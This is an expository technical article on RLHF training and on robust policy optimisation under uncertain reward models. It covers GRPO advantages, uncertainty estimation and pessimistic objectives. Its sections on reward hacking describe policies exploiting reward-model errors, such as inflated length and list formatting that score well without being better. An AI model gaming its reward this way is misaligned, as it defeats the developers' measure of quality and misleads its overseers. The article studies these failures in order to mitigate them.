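# Robust policy optimisation and certified response weighting under uncertain preference models

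## How a language model is trained on learned preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output they would choose, and the language model is then trained to score well under the second model. Because the second model learns from a finite set of comparisons, it makes errors that nobody can list in advance, and training moves the language model toward high-scoring outputs, including those scored too highly by mistake. Robust policy optimisation methods allow for such errors. Some optimise for the worst case among the preferences that are plausible given the data, some keep the language model near text that the data cover, and some give less weight to outputs whose scores are uncertain. Each method changes one part of the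 standard RLHF procedure.

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over responses y, where a *response* is one complete output.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The reward-model data covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

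A *preference model* is any learned model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The usual kind is a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely, by minimising

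Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 costs about 0.05; the same margin in the wrong direction costs about 3.05.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The scores therefore cannot show whether a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. The formula also assumes a single scale of quality for each prompt, so it cannot represent cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

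### The objective and its optimum

Training does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how heavily the training objective penalises this divergence.

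This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Bringing the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].

The product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to one over all responses. Let Z be its sum, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Then

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the unique best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, π* does too, whatever the response's score.

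When β is small, the exponential turns small reward errors into large differences in how often the policy produces a response. Suppose the reference policy produces two equally good responses equally often, but the reward model overrates one of them by a single point. The optimal policy then produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

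Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason does not apply when no learned model scores the responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, train on mathematics problems whose answers a fixed rule can check, and set β to zero.

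### The policy gradient

The formula for π* does not say how to reach it, because summing over every possible response to find Z is out of the question. Developers instead improve the policy in small steps. Text is discrete, so they cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the words. They differentiate the probabilities:

∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y)·∇π(y) = Σ π(y)·r(y)·∇log π(y) = E[r(y)·∇log π(y)].

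The middle step uses the identity ∇π = π·∇log π. We can then estimate the right-hand side by averaging over sampled responses, using only their scores and the gradients of their log-probabilities.

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward leaves this expectation unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the response. The subtracted term is b·E[∇log π(y)] = b·∇Σπ(y), and the probabilities always sum to one, so its gradient is zero. A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage* A, and the policy gradient becomes

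∇J = E[A(y)·∇log π(y)].

The KL penalty can be applied in the reward or in the loss. InstructGPT's developers subtracted it from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds it to the loss as a separate term and computes the advantages from the reward alone.

### Advantages from a group of responses

Older methods train a further network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO): sample K responses to the same prompt, score them all, and use their average as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

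A_j = (r_j − mean(r_1, …, r_K)) / std(r_1, …, r_K).

Liu and colleagues argue that the division does not belong in the derivation, and they remove it. Their variant, Dr.GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), gives every token in response j the same advantage, A_j = r_j − mean(r_1, …, r_K).

Suppose four responses score 1.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3. Their mean is 1.0. The squared deviations are 0.81, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.35, so the standard deviation is 0.59.

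| Response | Reward | Dr.GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.18 |

If every gap is ten times smaller, giving rewards of 1.09, 1.01, 0.97 and 0.93, the Dr.GRPO advantages also become ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages don't change. This is a drawback with a learned reward model, because gaps of a few hundredths may be entirely error, and GRPO weights them as heavily as gaps ten times the size.

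With right-or-wrong rewards, the same division gives more relative weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. This narrows the gap in total absolute advantage between those prompts and evenly split ones, but doesn't reverse it. In a group of eight with seven correct responses, the wrong response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the correct ones get 0.38 each, so the absolute advantages add up to 5.3. In an even split, each wrong response gets −1 and each correct one gets 1, for a total of 8. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says that lopsided groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but in this example that is true only of the single wrong response.

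GRPO also averages its loss over the tokens of each response, so the penalty on each token of a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Dr.GRPO removes this averaging too. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method, the GRPO model's responses kept getting longer after its reward had begun to rise more slowly, while the Dr.GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter.

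The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it is not strictly independent of that response. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this does no harm, because the Dr.GRPO advantage equals the response's reward minus the average of the *other* rewards, times the constant (K − 1)/K. For response 1 above, the others average 0.7, so its lead is 1.2 and its advantage is three quarters of that, or 0.9. If the other scores are correct, the reward model would have to be overrating response 1 by more than 1.2 for the advantage to have the wrong sign. For response 2 the corresponding figure is 0.13, so a reward model accurate enough to get the sign right for response 1 may still get it wrong for response 2.

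### Why the sign of the advantage matters

Write g_j for ∇log π(y_j), the direction in parameter space that makes response j more likely. Suppose training takes a small step of size η using response j alone. The parameters move by η·A_j·g_j, and to first order, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out,

change in log π(y_j) ≈ η·A_j·‖g_j‖².

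The step size is positive and a squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of A_j determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its magnitude determines only by how much. An error that changes A_j from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the response's probability increase by less than it should, but an error that changes A_j from 0.1 to −0.1 makes the probability decrease when it should increase.

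A real update sums the contributions of the whole group, so the change in log π(y_j) is proportional to the sum over k of A_k·⟨g_k, g_j⟩, where ⟨g_k, g_j⟩ is the inner product of the directions for responses k and j. When two responses share most of their text, their directions overlap, and lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each mathematics question, made a single GRPO update, and compared the probability of the correct responses before and after. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell, typically where the wrong responses were almost right. Setting the negative advantages to zero made the gains several times larger on many of those questions, but it reduced average performance after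 full training by 1.3%, so the negative advantages also help training. The sign rule is therefore exact, to first order, for a response's own contribution, but it describes only a tendency in whether the response's probability rises or falls overall.

### Reward hacking and the gold-model experiment

*Reward hacking*, or over-optimisation, occurs when the score a policy is trained on keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Formal definitions differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical risk depends on whether training reaches the policies that exploit it. *Correlated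 Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's is not hacking, although it would be in the everyday sense.

Observing this requires a measure of true quality, but human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a policy on the score of one of these smaller models,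 the *proxy reward*, and tracked the policy's gold reward without training on it.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell as the proxy reward went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

gold reward = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b and hence a later peak. More comparisons helped as well, though below about 2,000 of them the proxies barely beat chance.

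Gao and colleagues also found that independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would slow the growth of the gold reward but could not make it fall. They attribute most of the fall to the policy leaving the region where the proxy's training data lie. They also found that the KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping, because the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

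The design has become the standard test setup. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses it with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and Ono and colleagues use it to evaluate their method. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat divergence between proxy and gold scores as the canonical sign of reward hacking. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the design on the grounds that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating people.

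The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human labellers. Its labels in the original experiment contained no noise, whereas InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists this greater consistency among the limitations of its own experiments. Gao and colleagues add that labels can miss what people want, as when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right, and that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models make the same mistake, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores, and the experiment will record this as an improvement.

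In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. It matched 79% of the held-out votes, but people wrote those stories, and the agreement may not carry over to stories written by a heavily trained policy. The paper therefore presents its rankings as conditional on that one judge, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for fresh human judgments of the finished system, which most experiments of this kind do not collect.

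## What is uncertain in a preference model and how it is measured

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons with the same settings, then had all ten score one correct answer to a question about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, although the models differed only by chance in training. Even if the scores had agreed, they could all have been wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The usual measures of uncertainty detect errors on which plausible models differ, but errors that all of them share are much harder to detect.

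### Where the errors come from

With too few comparisons, many scoring functions fit the data about equally well, and which one training finds depends on chance. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute this to small datasets and the practice of stopping training after one or two passes over the data. More comparisons reduce this error, which typically shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many.

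Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't correct for wrong labels. If labellers press the wrong button on 10% of comparisons, whatever the pair, a response with a true lead of 3 wins 86% of the recorded comparisons instead of 95%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 86% into a lead of 1.8, and more data only make that estimate more precise. These mistakes don't change the ranking of responses, but mistakes that favour one kind of response can. If labellers are reliably persuaded by confident wrong answers, more of their labels will teach the model to prefer such answers.

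Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability vary from one labeller to another. Their formula is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(s·(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

where s depends on facts about the labeller. A positive s means that the labeller tends to pick the better response, zero means a coin toss, and a negative s means that the labeller tends to pick the worse one. Fitting s and r together can separate careful labellers from careless ones, but only with help from outside the data. If we reverse the sign of every s and every r, the predictions stay the same, so the comparisons alone cannot show that most labellers are right. The model gets round this by fixing one term of the reliability formula in advance.

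People also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 60% of people prefer response A, more comparisons will establish the 60% but will never reveal what the next person would choose. Statisticians call this irreducible part *aleatoric* uncertainty, and call uncertainty about the model itself *epistemic*. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the standard way of splitting the variance of a single choice:

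total variance = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)],

where p is the preference probability and varies across the plausible models. Suppose two equally plausible models give 50% and 90%. The total is 0.21, of which 0.04 is epistemic and 0.17 aleatoric. More comparisons would remove the 0.04 by showing which model is right, but the choice would still be uncertain.

A preference model of the wrong form has an error that more data can't remove. For example, a model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle of preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that this error interacts with training. A reward model of the wrong form can at best be the closest approximation for the responses it was fitted to, and the closest approximation changes as the policy starts to produce different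 responses. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited reinforcement learning.

The remaining source of uncertainty is responses unlike the training data. Collecting comparisons of these responses reduces it a great deal, at least until the policy changes again, while more comparisons like those already in the training data help little. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate from a partly finished solution how likely the final answer is to be right. Without correction, these models consistently overestimated the chance of success, more so when a weaker language model was writing the solution.

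### Ensembles and their shared errors

The most common way to measure uncertainty is with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately. The mean of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty.

Because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, two models can agree on every comparison while one scores every response to a prompt 5 points higher. The standard deviation of their scores then shows a disagreement that doesn't exist. To correct this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models toward a common centre. Measuring the standard deviation of reward differences also works, because the constants cancel. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), however, ten small scoring layers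 trained on top of one frozen language model gave scores that varied by more than constant offsets could explain.

Small ensembles also give poor estimates of their own spread. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. The error is 47% with ten members, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200.

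Shared errors are the more serious weakness, and Eisenstein and colleagues documented them in 2023. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter versions had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models agree less about how to rank the policy's responses. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more than models that didn't, so an ensemble built on one pretrained model understates the uncertainty.

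Even the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately shared some errors. About 8% of the responses in the data for a helpful assistant were formatted as lists, and the rate differed little between preferred and rejected responses. After training against an ensemble, the policy produced lists about half the time. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so the problem did not show up as disagreement between them.

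Ensemble member k's score can be written as r* + b + u_k, where r* is the true reward, b is an error common to all members and u_k is the member's own independent error. The standard deviation across members measures only the independent errors, and averaging more members reduces only those errors. If the true reward is 1 and three members give 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the standard deviation is 0.1 but the mean is wrong by 3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the best one for the members' average reward, including whatever bias they share. Rules that lower the reward where members disagree therefore do not remove b.

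Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the shared errors arise because all the members of an ensemble may extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty there, but estimate it well near the boundary between good and bad responses. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same pattern from Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation. It switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes.

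### A Gaussian posterior over the last layer

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the score is the inner product w·z, up to a constant. If we hold the features fixed, the question becomes which weights w are plausible given the comparisons. The *Laplace approximation* answers it with a bell curve centred on the fitted weights ŵ, narrow in directions where the training loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat:

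w ~ N(ŵ, H⁻¹), with H = λI + Σ p_i(1 − p_i)·d_i·d_iᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons. For comparison i, d_i is the difference between the two responses' features and p_i is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The constant λ expresses how strongly we expected small weights before seeing any data. For two new responses whose features differ by d,

Var[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] = dᵀH⁻¹d.

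If d is instead the difference between one response's features and its group's average, the same expression gives the variance of that response's Dr.GRPO advantage.

Suppose λ = 1 and the data contain 100 comparisons of evenly matched responses that differ only by one unit in feature 1. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the curvature in that direction, which totals 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26. The reward difference between two responses one unit apart in feature 1 therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√26, or about 0.2. Feature 2 never varied in the data, so a one-unit difference there has a standard deviation of 1, and a five-unit difference has a standard deviation of 5. The posterior thus assigns high uncertainty to responses with unfamiliar features, which an ensemble may fail to do.

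The posterior variance can flag a strange response only if the network gives it unfamiliar features. If the network gives it features similar to those of ordinary responses, the variance stays small. The posterior also captures only the uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons. Its variance shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate in every feature direction, even if the labels are biased or the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

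The method takes little computation because developers can apply it to a finished reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final layer of about 512 parameters. Computing H takes a full pass over the comparisons, and repeating that pass becomes a burden when new ones keep arriving. To avoid this, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and drops the factor p_i(1 − p_i). That factor never exceeds one quarter, so dropping it gives every comparison at least four times its original weight, and the resulting widths need separate calibration.

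### A set of plausible models

One can also specify a set of plausible models without assigning them probabilities. Ono and colleagues use all last-layer weights within a distance ε of the fitted ones. Across this set, the lead of one response over another ranges from ŵ·d − ε‖d‖ to ŵ·d + ε‖d‖.

An example shows how a set differs from a distribution. Suppose ten reward models are plausible. Nine put response A ahead of B by 1 point, and the tenth puts B ahead by 3. If all ten are equally probable, A's expected lead is 0.6, and a policy that maximises expected reward should favour A. The set gives only a range for the lead, from −3 to 1, which doesn't settle which response is better. Now suppose new evidence cuts the tenth model's probability to 1%. The expected lead rises to 0.96, but the set stays the same until somebody decides to exclude that model. Adding ten more copies of the majority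 model would also raise the expected lead without changing the set.

Averaging over reward models requires a distribution, whose probabilities may be wrong. A set gives only bounds, which are guaranteed to hold for the true reward only if the set contains it. Ono and colleagues' set needs no preference data, which is useful when a developer has downloaded someone else's reward model, but it allows as much error for a feature tested in thousands of comparisons as for one never tested. The Laplace posterior can supply a better-shaped set: all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ε². The lead can then differ from its fitted value by at most ε of its own standard deviations.

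### Conformal intervals, step by step

An interval gives a lower and an upper limit for one response, but methods differ in what it is meant to contain. Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals for the underlying reward, and for the difference between two rewards, assuming that reward is a linear function of known features. The width of these intervals shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate. *Conformal calibration* instead produces an interval for the rating a response would receive. It does not assume that the reward model is correct, and because ratings vary, its interval need not shrink to a point.

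*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds such intervals before policy training starts. The method requires numerical ratings rather than comparisons, and it sets some of the rated responses aside for calibration.

1. **Quantile outputs.** In place of one score, the reward model outputs K + 1 numbers, q_0 to q_K. The number q_k estimates the level below which a fraction k/K of the ratings would fall. Training uses the *pinball loss*, which at level τ charges τ for each point by which the output is too low and 1 − τ for each point by which it is too high. At τ = 0.9 guessing low costs nine times as much as guessing high, so the output settles where 90% of ratings lie below it. The median serves as the reward.

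2. **Conformity score.** The quantiles cut the rating scale into K neighbouring intervals. For a response in the calibration set, take the shortest single interval, then the shortest run of two, then of three, and so on. The conformity score is the length of the first run that contains the actual rating. Suppose K = 4 and response A has quantiles 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.4 and 5.0. The shortest runs are 3.0–3.4, 2.5–3.4, 1.0–3.4 and the whole range. If people rated A at 2.8, its score is 2; if they rated it at 4, its score is 4.

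3. **Threshold.** Choose a permitted miss rate α. With n calibration responses, sort their scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.1 and n = 99, that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it equals 3.

4. **Interval.** Every new response gets its own shortest run of three intervals. A new response with A's quantiles gets 1.0–3.4. Response B, with quantiles 2.0, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.6, gets 2.8–3.6. Both have a median of 3.0, but B's interval is a third as wide.

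Pan and colleagues go on to use the width to shrink the advantages of uncertain responses.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration responses and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new response's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks (ties aside), so with a probability of at least 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. Bad quantiles make the intervals wide, but the intervals still cover the ratings at least 90% of the time.

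The proof has one gap. It assumes that each run contains the shorter ones, so that a score at or below the threshold guarantees a rating inside the interval. Pan and colleagues list exchangeability as the theorem's only condition. They introduce the assumption that ratings have a single peak, which keeps the runs nested, for a later theorem. Without that assumption, this step can fail. With quantiles 0, 0.1, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the shortest interval is 0–0.1, but the shortest run of two is 2.0–2.4. A rating of 0.05 gets a score of 1 but lies outside the interval when the threshold is 2. One would expect ratings to have two peaks when people disagree.

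### Average coverage and coverage for each response

The 90% coverage is an average over responses. Suppose the intervals cover 97% of the ratings for the nine in ten responses that are ordinary, but only 27% for the one in ten that is unusual. The average is still 90%, but a reader who relied on the "90% interval" for an unusual response would be badly misled.

Pan and colleagues' second theorem concerns coverage for each response separately, which a measure of one response's reliability needs. It assumes that samples are independent, that quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles, and that the distribution of ratings has a single peak. Under those conditions, as the calibration set grows without limit, coverage approaches at least 1 − α for all but a vanishing share of responses. The theorem does not guarantee this for a calibration set of fixed size. The share is also measured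 under the distribution that supplied the data, so the exceptions can include responses that almost never occur there but that reinforcement learning may make common.

### What happens when the policy changes

In the example above, suppose training shifts the policy until half of its responses are of the unusual kind. Average coverage drops from 90% to 62%, although neither the reward model nor the threshold has changed. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the *total variation distance* between the calibration distribution and the current one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. After long training that distance can approach 1, at which point the guarantee no longer ensures any coverage.

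In Pan and colleagues' design, the premise is doubtful even before the first update, because the calibration responses come from the preference dataset and not from the policy. They acknowledge that severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable, and they expect intervals to widen for responses in thinly covered regions. The pinball loss doesn't ensure this widening, because it trains the network to estimate how much ratings vary among responses like those in the data. Far from the data, the quantiles are extrapolations, like any other output of the network.

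In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for not correcting for such shifts and try to correct for them. They generate the calibration responses with the initial policy. At each training step, they weight each calibration response by the ratio of how often the current policy produces that kind of response to how often the initial policy did. If one kind makes up 10% of the calibration set and 40% of current output, each response of that kind gets a weight of 4.

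Computing such weights for whole texts is difficult. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that for most sequence models nobody can calculate the probabilities. Language models are an exception, since they generate text one token at a time and give each token a probability, but a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A policy that favours each token by just 5% more than before gives a 200-token response a weight of about 17,000, and a few such responses would determine the threshold. Lee and colleagues avoid this by having a language model judge each response and sorting the responses into a few judgment states.

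The correction needs two assumptions. First, every state that the current policy reaches must occur in the calibration distribution, because no weight can make up for a missing state. Second, responses in the same state must have about the same distribution of true rewards as they did in calibration. Reward hacking threatens the second assumption. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge places in the state for sound ones, the true rewards in that state fall even though the state looks the same.

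The other remedy is to recalibrate on fresh responses. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this at regular intervals during training, although it uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, not to bound rewards. Its coverage theorem holds for a fixed policy, so each recalibration renews the guarantee only for the policy that supplied the responses. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of tests can mark the new responses automatically, but recalibrating for human preferences would need new human ratings each time.

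### Whether the estimates predict actual error

Pan and colleagues tested their method on three datasets of rated responses: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They held out 20% of each training set for calibration and set α to 0.1. They ranked the test responses by each competing method's own uncertainty estimate, then measured how well the method's scores predicted the ratings of the least uncertain half. The naive baseline had no uncertainty estimate, so they evaluated it on random halves.

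| Dataset | Measure | Naive baseline | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | R² | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| HelpSteer | Squared error | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | R² | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| UltraFeedback | Squared error | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | R² | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Squared error | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

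R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain. The method ranks first throughout, but its lead on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback is small and the figures have no error bars. Each method both chooses its half and predicts the ratings in it, so a method with better predictions but mediocre estimates of its own errors could still rank first. The main limitation is that the figures show that narrow intervals tend to go with accurate scores, but do not measure coverage, which is whether 90% of ratings fell inside the intervals.

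*RewardUQ* tests calibration more directly. A preference model is *calibrated* if, among the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins 80% of the time. The paper compared Monte Carlo dropout, the last-layer posterior and two kinds of ensemble, training them on three preference datasets and testing them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was typically below 10 percentage points, and the limits on the probabilities were typically off by less than 4 points. The last-layer posterior did best in most settings, but it lost to an ensemble of small scoring networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to score responses.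 Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

Two features of the scoring make these results harder to interpret. The error for the limits counts only violations, so limits of 0% and 100% would score perfectly. The study also counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap, which can make a ranking look uncertain even when every ensemble member agrees on it. For example, if three members score response A at 3, 4 and 5, and response B at 2, 3 and 4, intervals of two standard deviations overlap widely, yet every member scores A exactly 1 higher.

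Hard labels can spoil calibration. Hahami and colleagues note that a pair on which 51% of people agree can end up with the same hard label as one on which 99% agree, and they recommend recording the annotator's confidence. How much this matters depends on where the label comes from. If it is one random person's choice, the labels across many similar pairs will reflect the 51%. If it is always the majority's choice, or always the response that a gold model scores higher, the labels no longer reflect the 51%, and the loss keeps falling as the model's margin grows.

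Calibration on familiar text may not carry over to new text. In *Know What You Don't Know*, standard calibration methods performed poorly on competition mathematics problems outside the distribution they were fitted to, while the paper's own method brought the average error close to zero. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, and Pan and colleagues used the responses in their datasets. So neither study tested its estimates on responses from a policy trained to exploit the reward model, which is where reward hacking occurs.

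## Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Given a set of plausible reward models, a developer can train the policy against whichever one scores it lowest. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means acting on a low plausible estimate of reward instead of the best estimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that pessimism reduces overestimates but adds underestimates. This tradeoff can make sense in RLHF because training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so an overrated response soon becomes common, while an underrated one stays rare.

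### The max-min objective

Write R for the uncertainty set, the collection of reward models regarded as plausible. The max-min objective is

maximise over π: min over r in R of E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

An imagined adversary sees the policy and then picks the model in R that gives it the lowest expected reward. If R contains the true reward, the policy's true expected reward is at least its expected reward under that model. This lower bound is a *certificate*, a proved statement that holds for every model in a stated uncertainty set. It gives no guarantee about the true reward if the set excludes it. Ahmed, Wang and Wang apply the same principle to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model is enough to reach the robust optimum.

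Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but the worst case also depends on where each model's zero lies. Suppose R contains two models, one that scores response A higher than B by 1 and one that scores B higher by 3, and ignore the KL penalty. If both models score B at 0, A is worth 1 or −3, and the max-min policy always produces B. If both score A at 0, B is worth −1 or 3, and the policy always produces A. If we centre each model's two scores on 0, the policy produces A and B equally often. The preferences are identical in all three cases, so a developer has to choose a zero point. One sensible choice is the score of a reference response, which makes the objective to maximise the guaranteed improvement over that response.

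### Three rules for an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores r_1, …, r_K into a single reward.

| Rule | Reward for a response |
|---|---|
| Mean | m = (r_1 + … + r_K)/K |
| Minimum | the lowest of r_1, …, r_K |
| Variance-penalised | m − λ·v, where v is the average of (r_k − m)² |

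The mean is not pessimistic, so one member that badly overrates a response can raise it enough for the policy to exploit the error. The minimum prevents this if at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. But a single member that underrates a good response is enough to suppress it. λ sets the strength of the variance penalty, and its right value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. None of the three rules removes an error that all the members share.

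The minimum rule is stricter than the max-min objective, because the minimum can come from a different model for each response. In the centred version of the example above, A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5 under one model, while A scores −1.5 and B scores 1.5 under the other. A policy that produces both equally often averages 0 whichever model is right. The minimum rule scores A at −1.5 and B at −0.5, so the policy always produces B, which guarantees only −0.5.

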